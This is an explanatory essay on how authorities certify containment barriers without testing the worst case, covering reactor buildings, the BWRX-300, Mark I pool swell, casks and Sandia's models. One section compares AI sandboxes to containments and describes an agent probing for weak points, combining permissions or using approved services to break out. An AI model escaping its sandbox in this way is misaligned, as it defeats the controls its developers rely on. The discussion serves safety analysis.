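# Certifying Containment Against Failure Modes That Have Not Been Tested

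## What is a containment, and what does certifying one mean?

A containment building is the steel or concrete structure that encloses a nuclear reactor and forms the last barrier between its radioactive material and the outside world. Every commercial power reactor that the United States has approved for construction has one, according to a Sandia National Laboratories (2006) overview of containment research for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. The most common American type is a large, strong shell, usually of concrete with a steel lining.

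The cooling water in such a reactor is very hot and under high pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the water bursts out as steam, which can carry radioactive material from damaged fuel. The building has to withstand the pressure and let very little escape. During normal operation, it has no such steam to contain, though it still shields people from radiation and protects the reactor from storms and flying debris. According to a 1965 definition reprinted in the NRC's *Functional Containment Performance Criteria Background*, containment "is usually not required for routine operations". *Design of Reactor Containment Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2004), from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), likewise describes most containment systems as on standby while a plant runs normally.

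Engineers do not test a finished containment building by staging the worst accident inside it. Under the current guide, the IAEA's *Design of the Reactor Containment and Associated Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), they raise the pressure inside the building to at least the design pressure before the reactor first runs, and they measure how fast the building leaks. These tests involve no burning hydrogen or molten fuel, and the IAEA advises setting test pressures that do not overstress the structure. A more realistic test would require melting a reactor core inside a finished plant, which would ruin the plant and, if the building failed, release the material it is meant to hold. Such a test would also provide little evidence about other plants because, according to Sandia, no two American containments are identical, even in so-called twin units.

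Authorities face versions of this difficulty with jet-engine casings, battery enclosures and underground waste repositories. They approve the barrier before anyone has seen how it performs in the worst event it may have to contain.

### The basic terms

A containment, as the term is used here, is a barrier or set of barriers meant to keep something harmful inside a boundary when other protections have failed. It need not be a building. NRC staff use the term "functional containment" for advanced reactors that have no pressure-holding shell, and define it as "a barrier, or set of barriers taken together" that effectively limits the release of radioactive material. In one gas-cooled design, the most important of those barriers is the coating on the fuel particles. The IAEA glossary defines confinement as the function of preventing or controlling a release, and containment as the means of doing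 it.

A barrier includes its openings. Sandia National Laboratories noted that a reactor containment includes the airlocks, hatches, pipe and cable passages, and anything else that completes the pressure boundary, although people tend to picture only the shell. The IAEA recommends treating even a thin sampling line as an extension of the containment if it could carry radioactive material outside.

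A breach is any passage of the harmful thing, or of its effects, across the boundary. Small breaches are routine. Even "leak-tight" structures leak a finite amount, according to the 1965 definition, so each American plant has a maximum permitted leak rate, typically under one per cent of the building's atmosphere per day. A study of severe accidents that the NRC published in 1990 classified larger breaches by how long the building would take to lose its pressure. A "leak" would halt a slow build-up of pressure but take more than two hours to depressurise the building. A "rupture" would depressurise it within two hours. In a "catastrophic rupture", the building would lose a substantial part of its boundary. Sandia's overview suggests that the two-hour line came from the minimum time needed to evacuate the neighbourhood.

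Material can also escape while every wall is intact, for example through a pipe that crosses the boundary if a valve that should have closed stays open. Engineers call this bypass. The 1990 study recognised bypass as a danger but did not count it as containment failure, so by its definition a building could release its contents without having failed.

A failure mode is a particular way a barrier can stop working. A reactor building may tear under slow overpressure, crack under a shock wave, or let molten fuel through its floor. Flying objects may pierce it from inside or outside.

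The design basis is the set of events and loads that an authority requires a design to withstand. The authority chooses this set and could choose a different one. American regulators included the steam from a broken coolant pipe but excluded the gross rupture of the reactor vessel, the thick steel pot that holds the fuel, because they did not think such a rupture credible. A first draft of the American design criteria, in 1965, would have required containments to withstand a full core meltdown, but the final version of 1971 left out that requirement. The IAEA now recommends that designers of new plants assume a core melt, however improbable they estimate it to be.

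Margin is the gap between the load a barrier is required to carry and the load at which it fails. If a building must carry 60 pounds per square inch and would tear at 150, its margin is 90 pounds per square inch, or a factor of 2.5. That margin applies only to pressure and does not show whether the building would withstand a pool of molten fuel on its floor. Even for a single kind of load, a large margin is most useful when the barrier weakens gradually. The IAEA asks designers for enough margin to avoid "cliff edge effects", in which a slightly more severe event causes a sudden and much worse outcome.

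### The conditional form of a certificate

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a design meets stated requirements under stated conditions. The vocabulary varies. The NRC certifies standard reactor designs and separately licenses individual plants, while other industries speak of approval or type certificates. The finding has the same logical form in each case, which for a reactor building runs roughly as follows:

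*If assumptions A₁, A₂, … Aₙ are true, then for every load L in the design basis D, the leakage under L stays at or below the limit r.*

Official documents state the conditions. The NRC's general criterion for containments requires an "essentially leak-tight barrier" and requires the building to stay within its important design conditions "for as long as postulated accident conditions require". The postulated accidents are the ones that the designer and the authority have agreed to assume. In one American design-certification rule, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, the certified information includes the design description, inspections, tests, analyses, acceptance criteria and significant site parameters. A company that built the same design on a site outside those parameters could not simply carry the finding over. The IAEA similarly asks engineers to document the assumptions in their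 calculations and to use a computer code only within the range for which it has been validated.

A certified barrier can therefore fail while its certificate remains correct, because an assumption may turn out to be false or a load may fall outside D. The finding is wrong only if the barrier leaks too much when the assumptions hold and the load lies within D. This distinction matters to anyone trying to learn from the failure, since calculating the listed loads more carefully would not have helped with a load that was missing from the list.

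A load outside the design basis does not always breach the barrier. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, part of a reactor core melted and hydrogen burned inside the containment building, where one sensor recorded a pressure spike of 28 pounds per square inch. The design basis did not include severe accidents of this kind. The building held because its designers had made it strong enough to withstand a different accident, but the licence had given no grounds for predicting whether it would hold.

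### Tested, untested and unknown failure modes

Engineers have tested slow overpressure as a failure mode. They pressurise finished containments to at least the design pressure, and researchers at Sandia pressurised scale models to failure. Some uncertainty remains because a model is smaller and simpler than the building it represents, but engineers have measurements to work from.

If a reactor loses its cooling water, the core may melt through the bottom of the reactor vessel and then through the concrete floor into the ground. Engineers have known about this possibility, called melt-through, since the 1960s. The 1990 study listed it among the challenges to a containment but concentrated on overpressure and heat. Sandia's tests on models of whole containments didn't cover it either, because the researchers loaded every model with static pressure at ambient temperature. Melt-through is therefore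 an untested failure mode for the complete building. Engineers have identified it, but no representative test has covered it. They can still estimate how fast the concrete would erode, or put a structure under the vessel to catch the melt.

An unknown failure mode is one that nobody involved in the approval has identified. Examples become visible only afterwards, and the record of who had thought of what is seldom clean. Melt-through itself is probably the nearest case in the history of these buildings. By Sandia National Laboratories' account, it was in 1966 that studies of a melting core, together with doubts about the reactor vessel, called into question the assumption that containment was an independent barrier, one that would stand whatever happened to the reactor inside it. For a building approved some years earlier, melt-through may well have been an unknown failure mode. By the end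 of 1966 it was a known and untested one, though nobody had touched the concrete. (Someone may have raised the possibility earlier without any effect on the approvals, which is why the example fits only loosely.)

When a failure mode is known but untested, an authority can list it among its assumptions, demand a calculation, refuse approval or accept the risk openly. An unknown failure mode appears in neither the design basis nor the certificate, and nobody designs a test for it, although a test with another purpose may reveal it by chance.

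### Kinds of evidence

An authority that cannot watch the worst case has to reason from other evidence, usually from several kinds at once.

Calculation predicts how a barrier will respond from equations and material properties. An American reactor safety study of the 1970s used computer and hand calculations, but no experiments, to estimate when containments would fail. A component test puts one part, such as an airlock or a seal, under accident conditions. A scale model reproduces the whole barrier at a size that researchers can afford to destroy; Sandia's models of containment buildings ranged from one thirty-second to one quarter of full size. A full-scale test puts the real article under the conditions it is certified for. The pressure test on a finished reactor building comes close to this, but it covers only pressure. Operating experience is the record of what has happened to similar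 equipment in use or in routine checks. For example, when steam generators failed during pressure tests, an advisory committee began to doubt that the rupture of a reactor vessel was impossible. Expert judgement uses specialists' estimates to fill gaps in the other evidence, as when a panel supplied the 1990 study with probabilities of containment failure at different pressures. A proof is a mathematical demonstration that a system, as described, cannot enter a forbidden state. Proof suits software better than concrete, and it applies to the real system only as far as the description is accurate.

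Agreement between different kinds of evidence is worth less than it seems if they share a source. The experts on the 1990 panel worked partly from earlier structural calculations, so an error in those calculations could have passed into their estimates. Agreement between the two would then not have confirmed either. Calculations also have to be checked against experiments, and Sandia concluded in 1980 that there were too few data on the ultimate strength of containments to show that the calculations were reliable.

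### The AI sandbox as a containment

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools such as a command line or a browser. A program around the model runs each command the model writes and returns the result, and the model then writes another. This cycle can repeat many times without a person checking each step.

An AI sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to limit what an AI agent can reach during training or testing. It may, for instance, give the agent a simulated computer with its own files, no passwords to other systems, and a network connection that is closed or limited to a short list of approved addresses. Developers also train agents to follow instructions and may monitor the agents as they work. The sandbox is a backup in case those protections fail, which makes it a containment in the same sense as the reactor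 building. Several sandboxes failed or proved too permissive in 2026.

Most of the other terms also apply to a sandbox. A breach occurs if the agent copies a file to an outside machine, or if it gets an approved service to act outside for it, in which case only the effects cross the boundary. The sandbox has openings because the agent needs software and data and its developers need the results. These openings are part of the barrier, as pipes and hatches are in a reactor building. The idea of a tolerable leak rate fits a sandbox poorly, because a reactor building can lose a little air every day and stay within its limits, but a single short password leaked from a sandbox may be enough to open another system.

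A physical load also differs in that it does not search for weak points in the barrier. Steam pushes on the whole inner surface of a reactor building, and the wall may tear at a poor weld, but the poor weld does not raise the pressure. Engineers can therefore list the loads largely without regard to the barrier's hidden flaws, and they can estimate the frequency of rare events. In 1974 the American advisory committee on reactor safety put the chance of a reactor vessel failing at less than one in a million per year.

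An agent may search for a way past a barrier by trying one route, reading the error message and trying another, or by combining two permissions that are harmless separately. It needs no hostile purpose to do this, and may do it just because the barrier keeps it from completing its task. The load on the barrier then depends on where the barrier is weak, and the agent can find a flaw that ordinary use would almost never expose. The IAEA guide notes that a nuclear plant's containment also protects against malicious acts directed at the plant, but nuclear standards largely cover deliberate attack in separate publications on security, to which the guide refers designers. The designer of a sandbox cannot treat attack as a separate subject, because the sandbox has to contain the possible attacker.

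## How do authorities approve a containment before a full-scale test?

American regulators approve a reactor containment mainly on the basis of calculations, and the finished building must then pass a pressure test and a leak test. If the designer leaves out an accident, the calculated pressure may be too low and the wall too weak, and engineers will test the wall at a pressure based on the same incomplete calculation.

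### From postulated accident to finished building

The designer starts with a list of accidents. Under the U.S. criteria reproduced in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a containment must withstand the pressure and temperature calculated for "any loss-of-coolant accident", with sufficient margin and without exceeding its leak limit. The designer must therefore analyze a range of pipe breaks, because the break that causes the highest pressure may not cause the highest temperature. For the BWRX-300, a boiling-water reactor of about 300 megawatts designed by GE Vernova Hitachi, the analysis covers large and small breaks inside the containment.

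Analysts then calculate how much pressure the steam would produce in the containment. In the BWRX-300 method that the NRC reviewed, a computer code called TRACG models the reactor vessel, and another called GOTHIC models the containment around it. The pressure rises as long as the escaping steam brings in energy faster than cold surfaces and cooling systems remove it. Analysts generally choose unfavourable inputs. For instance, they may assume that the reactor was running slightly above full power and that one safety system fails to start. The designer sets the design pressure at or above the highest pressure they calculate.

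Structural rules turn that pressure into steel and concrete. An early American draft, by Schauer (1967), in *Tentative Basis for Structural Concrete Containment Acceptance*, shows the reasoning in a simple form. The structure had to carry

*C = 1.0 × OP + 1.5 × DBA*

where OP stands for the operating loads, such as the building's own weight, and DBA for the loads of the design-basis accident. An accident pressure of 40 pounds per square inch would thus require a structure able to carry 60. If the accident coincided with the design earthquake, the factor on each fell to 1.25, and for the largest earthquake considered it fell to 1.0, so the draft asked for less reserve as the combination became less likely. Schauer also reduced the strength that a designer could claim for the materials, to 95 per cent for reinforcing steel in tension and 85 per cent for concrete in shear, in case several small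 defects in materials and workmanship occurred together.

Factors of this kind allow for scatter in quantities that the designer has already considered. They may also help against an accident that nobody listed, but nobody chose them for that purpose. American rules now address hydrogen explicitly. The applicant must show by analysis that the containment would survive the burning of the hydrogen released if all the metal cladding around the fuel reacted with water, and the structure must in any case meet the code limits at 45 pounds per square inch. Applicants must also assess the impact of a large commercial aircraft. The evidence for these added events is mostly calculation.

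Once the building is complete, engineers pump air into it. For the BWRX-300, they will raise the pressure to 1.15 times the design value and compare how far the walls move with what the computer model predicted. A wall that moves too far points to a fault in the construction or the model.

Engineers run the leak test at the calculated accident pressure. They can calculate the mass of air inside from the gas law, *m = pV/RT*, where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *T* the absolute temperature and *R* a constant for air, and they track how fast the mass falls. Because so little leakage is permitted in a day, the temperature readings need to be accurate. An error of one degree Celsius in the average temperature changes the calculated mass by about a third of one per cent. Separate tests check hatches, pipe passages and valves.

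The two tests show that the building, as built, can carry a steady pressure somewhat above its design value and that it was tight when tested. Periodic leak tests check that it is still tight. Neither test exposes the wall to hot steam, an earthquake during an accident, a whipping pipe or burning hydrogen, and neither finds the pressure at which the building would fail. The tests also can't show that the analysts calculated the right accident pressure.

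### The American rule for new safety features

A designer who follows an established pattern can rely on decades of practice. Reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that use passive or other innovative means of safety, fall under a separate NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.43(e), which offers two routes to approval.

On the first route, the applicant must demonstrate how each safety feature performs, and how the features affect one another, through "analysis, appropriate test programs, experience, or a combination thereof". The applicant must also have enough data to check the computer codes over a sufficient range of normal conditions, disturbances and specified accidents. The second route is "acceptable testing of a prototype plant" over a similar range. The NRC may then impose extra requirements on the prototype, such as a remote site, to protect people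 during the tests.

The first route's requirement for data limits how far an applicant can rely on analysis alone, even though the "or", read by itself, would allow it. An applicant can't check a computer code against the code's own output. In practice, designers test parts and scaled systems. Westinghouse's AP600 reactor was designed to use gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, and Oregon State University tested a quarter-height, electrically heated model of its cooling system. The NRC certified the design in 1999 without a prototype plant. Even a prototype would not have provided a full-scale test of the worst case, because the rule refers to "specified accident sequences" and nobody would include a core melt among them.

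The rule applies to operating licences, design certifications and several other approvals, but it does not list construction permits. An American company can therefore start building before it has all the evidence, if it identifies the research it still needs and the NRC has reasonable assurance that the open safety questions will be settled before construction ends.

### The BWRX-300 containment

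The BWRX-300 shows how this works with an unfamiliar structure. An ordinary concrete containment has steel bars inside the concrete. GE Vernova Hitachi's design instead has concrete between two steel plates, which are joined by further plates with holes that let the wet concrete flow through. Factories can make the steel modules, and builders can fill them on site. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) BWRX-300 Chapter 9B* (2025) describes a reactor building that reaches about 34 metres below ground, with the containment inside it.

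No American or Canadian design code covered this kind of wall as the pressure boundary of a containment. The company therefore adapted the American rules for concrete containments, drew on the rules for steel structures, and asked the regulators to approve the result for this one design. It supported its equations with tests on 14 specimens at Purdue University in Indiana.

| Part of the building represented | Load | Specimens | Scale |
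|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation slab | Force across the thickness of the slab | 2 | 1:2 |
| Containment wall | Tension in two directions | 3 | 1:3 |
| Joint between containment wall and foundation | Shear along the wall | 2 | 1:3 |
| Joint between outer building wall and foundation | Shear along the wall and across it together | 2 | 1:3 |
| Outer building wall | Impact of a missile | 5 | 1:6 |

The engineers divided each measured strength by the strength their equations predicted, so a ratio above one meant the specimen was stronger than predicted. The limiting ratios ran from 1.24 to 1.74 when the predictions used the minimum material strengths a designer would assume, and from 1.11 to 1.45 when they used the actual strengths of the steel and concrete, with a reduction factor applied to the prediction. The lowest ratio in each set came from the wall in two-way tension, the specimen most like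 a containment under internal pressure. In the impact tests, the wall stopped the missile in four of five cases, and the NRC staff judged that the design method appeared conservative for these specimens.

Staff from the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) watched one of the tests in April 2023. According to their *Joint Report on GEH BWRX-300 Steel-Plate Composite Containment Vessel and Reactor Building* (2025), the programme had 15 tests. In this one, the laboratory held a steady force against a wall, as the surrounding earth would, and pushed the wall back and forth, as an earthquake would. The specimen reached three times the displacement at which it began to yield. The engineers stopped before any part of the connection failed, so they learned that the connection was stronger than the design required, but not how much stronger.

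None of the 14 specimens was a closed vessel, and the tests measured strength, not leakage. The engineers loaded pieces of wall and joint, so a computer model has to combine the results to represent a whole containment. The specimens were also smaller than the real parts. The NRC staff accepted the scaling partly because the specimens generally deformed in a ductile way, "which scales well". Ductile steel stretches at about the same stress in a small piece as in a large one. A large brittle structure, however, can fail at a lower stress than a small model of it, because the elastic energy available to drive a crack grows with the cube of the size, while the energy needed to open the crack grows only with the square.

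The NRC staff approved the method in August 2024 with 15 limitations and conditions. They capped wall thickness at 60 inches and concrete strength at 8,000 pounds per square inch, although the company had asked for 10,000. For walls loaded in shear along their length, they cut the total deformation allowed from 3 times the deformation at yield to 1.5 times. They also required details of the connections and a stricter check for burning hydrogen. The approval does not cover hatches, pipe passages or the containment's removable steel head, because those parts are designed under existing rules for steel vessels. This division of labour is reasonable, although many of the most likely leaks in a barrier are at its openings.

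Inspectors map the cracks in an ordinary concrete containment during the pressure test, but they can't do so here because steel plates hide the concrete. The company proposes to measure the movement of the walls and, in the first BWRX-300 only, strains in the plates. It also proposes to look for hidden voids with ultrasound or X-rays, and will fill full mock-ups to check that the concrete flows into every corner. The NRC accepted this plan in principle, on the condition that it sees the specific inspection methods for each plant. The final pressure test will provide less information about the new wall than it would about an ordinary concrete one, so the earlier specimens are more important.

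The 14 specimens came from Steel Bricks, a commercial product that represented the modules the BWRX-300 will use. By December 2025, further tests had been done on the modules themselves, but the Canadian regulator, the CNSC, had not yet received the results and said it could not comment on them. It had already licensed Ontario Power Generation to build a BWRX-300 in spring 2025. NRC and CNSC staff called the overall approach acceptable and left many details, including corrosion, ageing and contact between dissimilar metals, to later submissions.

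In the United States, the NRC staff finished their safety evaluation of a BWRX-300 at Clinch River, Tennessee, in June 2026. Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026) reported that they recommended a construction permit. The Commission approved it in late September, after a 14-month review. Its announcement, *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), states that the owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), needs a separate operating licence before it may load fuel. T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor* reported that TVA had not announced a construction date. The approval so far covers a design method and construction, and the pressure test on the finished American containment is probably years away.

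### Doing without a pressure-holding building

Some designers want to leave out the pressure-holding building and rely on functional containment, a set of barriers that starts with the fuel. The NRC staff proposed the approach in 2018 to the commissioners, who approved it that December.

The staff's main reason was that the traditional building is designed to contain the burst of steam from a broken pipe in a water-cooled reactor. Reactors cooled by liquid sodium or molten salt run at close to atmospheric pressure and produce no comparable burst. Helium-cooled reactors run at high pressure, but their designers argue that it is better to let the first rush of fairly clean helium escape, because the pressure from trapped helium would later push out any radioactive material released by the hot fuel. The regulator therefore sets a limit on the release of radioactive material and asks the designer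 to show that the barriers together meet it.

Full-scale testing is easier when the barrier is a coated fuel particle, which is about the size of a poppy seed and has layers of carbon and silicon carbide around a uranium kernel. Idaho National Laboratory irradiated such particles in a reactor, then heated them in furnaces to between 1,600 and 1,800 degrees Celsius to measure what escaped. Nobody can test many copies of a concrete building this way. But the result holds only for particles of the same quality, and a core contains a vast number of them, so the barrier depends on how well the factory controls defects. A shared cause, such as air or water entering a hot core, could also damage many particles at once.

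Critics object that the approach removes the one barrier that does not depend on the designer's understanding of the fuel. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has raised this objection to the sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and the power of a fast reactor can rise quickly in some accidents. The NRC staff completed their review in December 2025 but left the final judgement of the functional containment to the operating licence. Lyman also objected that adding a physical containment after construction had begun would be impractical.

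The NRC's licensing decisions have so far favoured the designers. In December 2023 it permitted Kairos Power to build Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee that combines coated particles with molten salt, and in early 2026 it issued a construction permit for Kemmerer, though neither permit allows operation. The argument about steam is sound for these coolants, but it covers only the load that pressure buildings were first meant to carry. A strong shell also offers some protection against accidents that nobody analysed, so a regulator who accepts a design without one needs more confidence that the list of accidents is complete.

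### Special conditions in aviation

Aviation authorities have a formal procedure for products that their rules did not foresee. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, finds its standards inadequate because of "a novel or unusual design feature", it writes special conditions for that product. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to the existing regulations. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment, and the final conditions bind the applicant like any other certification rule. The applicant must still agree with the FAA on how to show compliance, whether by test, analysis or both.

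The FAA's engine rules were written for engines that burn fuel, so in 2021 the agency issued special conditions for two electric engines that the company magniX had submitted for approval. European regulators also use special conditions, and in 2019 they published one for small aircraft that take off vertically.

The BWRX-300 approval followed a similar procedure, except that the company drafted the adapted rules and the regulator added limits. In both cases, the authority avoids applying rules that make no sense for a new technology. Both also require someone to foresee how the new feature could fail, with little experience to draw on. The FAA wrote special conditions for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, and a later section describes their failures in service.

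### Transport casks and the dispute over full-scale tests

American rules specify the accident that a cask carrying spent nuclear fuel must survive, but let the applicant choose how to prove that it would. The cask must withstand a 9-metre drop onto a flat, unyielding surface, a 1-metre drop onto a steel bar, a fire of 800 degrees Celsius for 30 minutes, and immersion in water, in that order. Afterwards, leakage and radiation must stay below set limits. The applicant may test a specimen or a scale model, or use another method that the NRC accepts, which in practice often means computer analysis supported by tests of parts.

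A cask dropped from 9 metres lands at about 48 kilometres an hour. The surface it hits matters as much as its speed, which may sound slow for a railway accident. Soil or a road would absorb part of the energy, but the unyielding surface leaves nearly all of it for the cask to absorb.

A scale model reproduces some of these events better than others. If a quarter-size cask of the same materials hits the surface at the same speed, the stresses are roughly those in the full-size cask, although they last a quarter as long. Fire is harder to scale because the time heat needs to soak through a solid grows with the square of its thickness. A quarter-size model heats through about sixteen times as fast, so a 30-minute fire corresponds to less than two minutes for the model. Seals and bolts are also hard to scale, since a scratch across a small seal doesn't leak in proportion to its size. Analysts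 therefore usually calculate the effects of fire and treat leakage measurements on models with caution.

Nevada has asked for full-scale tests of the casks before any large shipping campaign, because for decades it faced the possibility that the country's spent fuel would be sent to Yucca Mountain. Supporters point out that real accidents can exceed the regulatory test. In 2001, for example, a freight train burned for hours in a tunnel in Baltimore. The nuclear industry and the NRC have answered that the calculations are well checked, that casks have a good record, and that one full-scale test would cover only one angle of impact and one fire.

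Both sides can cite earlier tests. In the late 1970s Sandia National Laboratories drove trucks carrying full-size casks into a concrete wall and ran a locomotive into another cask. Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a fuel flask at about 160 kilometres an hour in 1984, and the flask lost almost none of its internal pressure. However, the Sandia casks were obsolete models, and a good result for one design is weak evidence about the seals and lids of another.

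In 2005 the NRC's commissioners approved a demonstration in which a train would strike a full-size rail cask, followed by a fire. It never took place. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, endorsed full-scale testing in 2006 as part of a wider programme of analysis and model tests, but saw no need to test casks to destruction. In 2024 the Department of Energy asked for comments on a possible full-scale demonstration. The rule has not changed, and the demonstration still appears to be a proposal.

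Nevada has the better case on one point, because a full-scale test would check the closure, the seals and the fire together, and models reproduce these least accurately. The test would add little to what engineers know about the steel body of a cask. It would be most useful if the analysts published their predictions beforehand.

### Are the reasons for testing less good ones?

Authorities and designers give four main reasons for accepting less than a full-scale test.

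Cost is a strong reason not to test a reactor building at full scale, but a weak reason not to test a cask. A rail cask costs millions of dollars, but its maker can build many to one design and each can make many journeys, so testing one adds relatively little to the cost of the programme. Standard reactor designs may weaken the cost argument for buildings too. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy intends to vary the BWRX-300 as little as possible between projects, and a costly test of one large specimen would then inform every later plant.

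The danger of a test usually comes from one ingredient, which testers can often leave out. For example, they can load a cask with dummy fuel or heat a containment specimen with clean steam. Danger is still a good reason not to melt a reactor core inside a finished plant, where the fuel is what's being studied and so can't be left out, but it is not a good reason to forgo tests with heat, steam or hydrogen on a specimen at a remote site.

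The fact that a test would destroy the article is a good reason not to run it only when there is no spare. Engine makers destroy an expensive engine in the fan-blade test, and researchers have burst models of containments. An underground waste repository can't be tested this way, because its builders can't copy the rock and wait ten thousand years.

An accident's rarity lowers the expected harm, and so may justify spending less on preventing it, but it is a poor reason to trust an untested barrier. If an accident has a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, it would happen about once in 2,500 years in a fleet of 400 reactors, so operating experience would almost never correct a mistaken calculation of what the containment would do. The one-in-a-million estimate is itself normally a calculation, and may rest on the same understanding of the plant as the design.

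## What did later tests show about reactor containments already licensed?

In the 1970s, engineers testing a new containment discovered forces that the designers of the older Mark I containment had not accounted for. The Mark I was already in service at plants across the United States. From the 1980s, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories tested licensed types more directly by pressurising models of them until they failed.

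### The Mark I and its pool of water

General Electric designed the Mark I for boiling-water reactors. The reactor sits inside a steel vessel called the drywell, which is shaped like an upside-down light bulb. Wide pipes lead down from the drywell to the torus, a ring-shaped steel chamber about half full of water, and end a few feet below the surface. If a coolant pipe breaks, steam flows from the drywell into the water and condenses. Water takes up far less room than steam, so the pressure stays low enough for a small containment. According to figures collected by Sandia National Laboratories, the Mark I at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, has about a ninth of the volume of the conventional containment at Zion, Illinois, but a similar design pressure (56 pounds per square inch, or psi, compared with 47 psi at Zion). Twenty-two of the 103 power reactors operating in the United States in 2006 had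 a Mark I.

The Mark I design had some experimental support. Between 1958 and 1962, engineers blew steam into pools of water for two Californian projects, Humboldt Bay and Bodega Bay, and found that the water condensed the steam well enough to limit the pressure. They were testing whether the idea worked and did not try to measure every force on the chamber. The Mark I's designers then allowed for pressure, heat, earthquakes and the weight of the water, but not for the force of violently moving water.

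That motion, which engineers call pool swell, begins before much steam reaches the pool. The drywell is full of gas, and water fills the lower ends of the pipes that lead from it into the pool. When a coolant pipe breaks, the rising pressure in the drywell pushes out this water and then the gas, which doesn't condense. The gas forms large bubbles that press down on the bottom of the torus and then throw the water above them upwards. The water strikes the pipework overhead and compresses the gas at the top of the torus, which pushes the whole chamber up against its supports.

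Steam follows the gas and condenses unevenly. While the flow is strong, the boundary between steam and water pulses at the end of each pipe. When the flow weakens, the steam bubbles collapse, water rushes up into the pipes, and fresh steam drives it out again. This "chugging" knocks the pipes sideways and shakes the walls. Relief valves produce similar forces even during ordinary disturbances, when they release steam into the same pool.

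General Electric discovered the accident forces during large-scale tests for a different design, the later Mark III, which also uses a pool. Tests in operating Mark I plants added evidence on the relief valves. The pressure test that each finished Mark I had passed could not have revealed these forces, because engineers had raised the pressure slowly and the water had stayed still. The people who approved the early plants appear not to have known that a torus could tear loose from its supports.

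### How the NRC treated plants that were already running

In February and April 1975 the NRC wrote to the owners of Mark I plants and asked them to calculate the new forces and their effect on the structure. The owners formed a group and divided the work into two stages. NUREG-0661, the NRC's 1980 safety evaluation of the second stage, describes both stages.

The first stage was to determine whether the plants could keep running in the meantime. The owners assessed them against the most probable pool forces, which were milder than the worst credible ones. In December 1977 the NRC accepted that the weakest part need only be strong enough to bear at least twice the expected load. The rules required a larger margin, so the NRC granted exemptions. Some plants also kept the drywell at a slightly higher pressure than the torus. This pushed water down inside the pipes, so an accident would expel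 less water and the pool would swell less.

Dale Bridenbaugh, who managed General Electric's review of the problem, thought this was not enough. He believed some plants should shut down until the analysis was finished. He resigned in 1976 with two colleagues.

In the second stage, the owners measured pool swell in a quarter-scale model and steam condensation in a full-scale slice of a torus. The NRC used the results to set the forces each plant had to withstand, aiming to restore the margin the designers had intended. Owners then strengthened the torus supports, shortened pipes, fitted deflectors under exposed pipework, and put perforated ends on the relief-valve lines to break up the bubbles. Much of this work was done in the early 1980s.

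The NRC's approach usefully made the reduced margin explicit, but for several years the case for continued operation relied on calculations of forces that engineers had only just discovered.

### Sandia's models

*Background Study and Preliminary Plans for a Program on the Safety Margins* (Blejwas, Dennis and colleagues, 1982) set out Sandia's plan to test how much load containments could carry beyond the design basis, for instance if hydrogen burned, molten fuel dropped into water, or geologists found a new fault near a plant.

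The plan proposed testing three types of containment construction under three loads (steady pressure, sudden pressure and earthquakes). The three types made up three-quarters of the American containments then operating or planned, but did not include the usual steel Mark I. Sandia's own tests of model containments later covered only steady pressure.

The first four models, in 1982 and 1983, were steel shells at 1/32 scale. Larger models followed, with hatches, pipe openings and hundreds of instruments. In nearly every test, the researchers pumped in dry nitrogen in steps, often over a day or more. Water would have been safer because it stores little energy under pressure, but nitrogen made small leaks easier to detect and did not damage the instruments.

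Both concrete models had a thin steel liner on the inside to keep them leak-tight. One had ordinary reinforcing bars, and the other was prestressed by steel cables, called tendons, which squeeze the wall inwards. Internal pressure must overcome this squeeze before it can stretch the wall.

| Model | Scale | Design pressure (psi) | Failure pressure (psi) | Ratio | Place and manner of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
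| Steel, 1984 | 1:8 | 40 | 195 | 4.9 | Tear at a stiffening rib near the equipment hatch; the vessel burst |
| Steel, 1996 | 1:10 overall, 1:4 in wall thickness | 113 | 676 | 6.0 | Tear beside a weld at the equipment hatch; leakage |
| Reinforced concrete, 1987 | 1:6 | 46 | 145 | 3.2 | Liner tear beside anchor studs, near an opening; leakage |
| Prestressed concrete, 2000 | 1:4 | 57 | 142 | 2.5 | Liner tear near the equipment hatch; leakage |
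| Same model, resealed, 2001 | 1:4 | 57 | 206 | 3.6 | Broken tendons; the wall burst |

The equipment hatch, which appears often in the table, is the large opening through which workers move machinery. A plain cylinder stretches evenly under pressure, but a hatch needs a thick, stiff steel collar, so the wall beside it has to stretch more. In the small steel models, a plain shell stretched by about 20 per cent before it burst, while one with stiffening rings failed after stretching less than 3 per cent.

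The steel and concrete models failed differently after the first tear. In the 1984 steel model, nothing behind the shell stopped the tear from spreading, and fragments flew more than 1,500 feet. The 1996 model had a second steel shell around it to imitate the concrete shield building of a real plant. The vessel pressed against this outer shell and leaked through a tear 190 millimetres long, but did not burst. In the concrete models, the wall continued to carry the load after the liner tore, and gas escaped through cracks in the concrete.

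Sandia never found the pressure at which the reinforced-concrete model itself would burst, because the model began leaking gas faster than the pumps could replace it. The leak grew from about 10 cubic feet per minute at 140 psi to about 4,000 at 145 psi, and the test ended there.

In 2000 the researchers pressurised the prestressed model. They detected a leak at 2.5 times the design pressure and continued to 3.3 times, when the pumps could no longer keep up with the leak. The tendons were still undamaged. A year later they sealed the liner with a rubbery membrane, filled nearly all the model with water and pressurised it again. Sensors picked up the sound of breaking tendon wires, and about six minutes later the wall burst at 3.6 times the design pressure.

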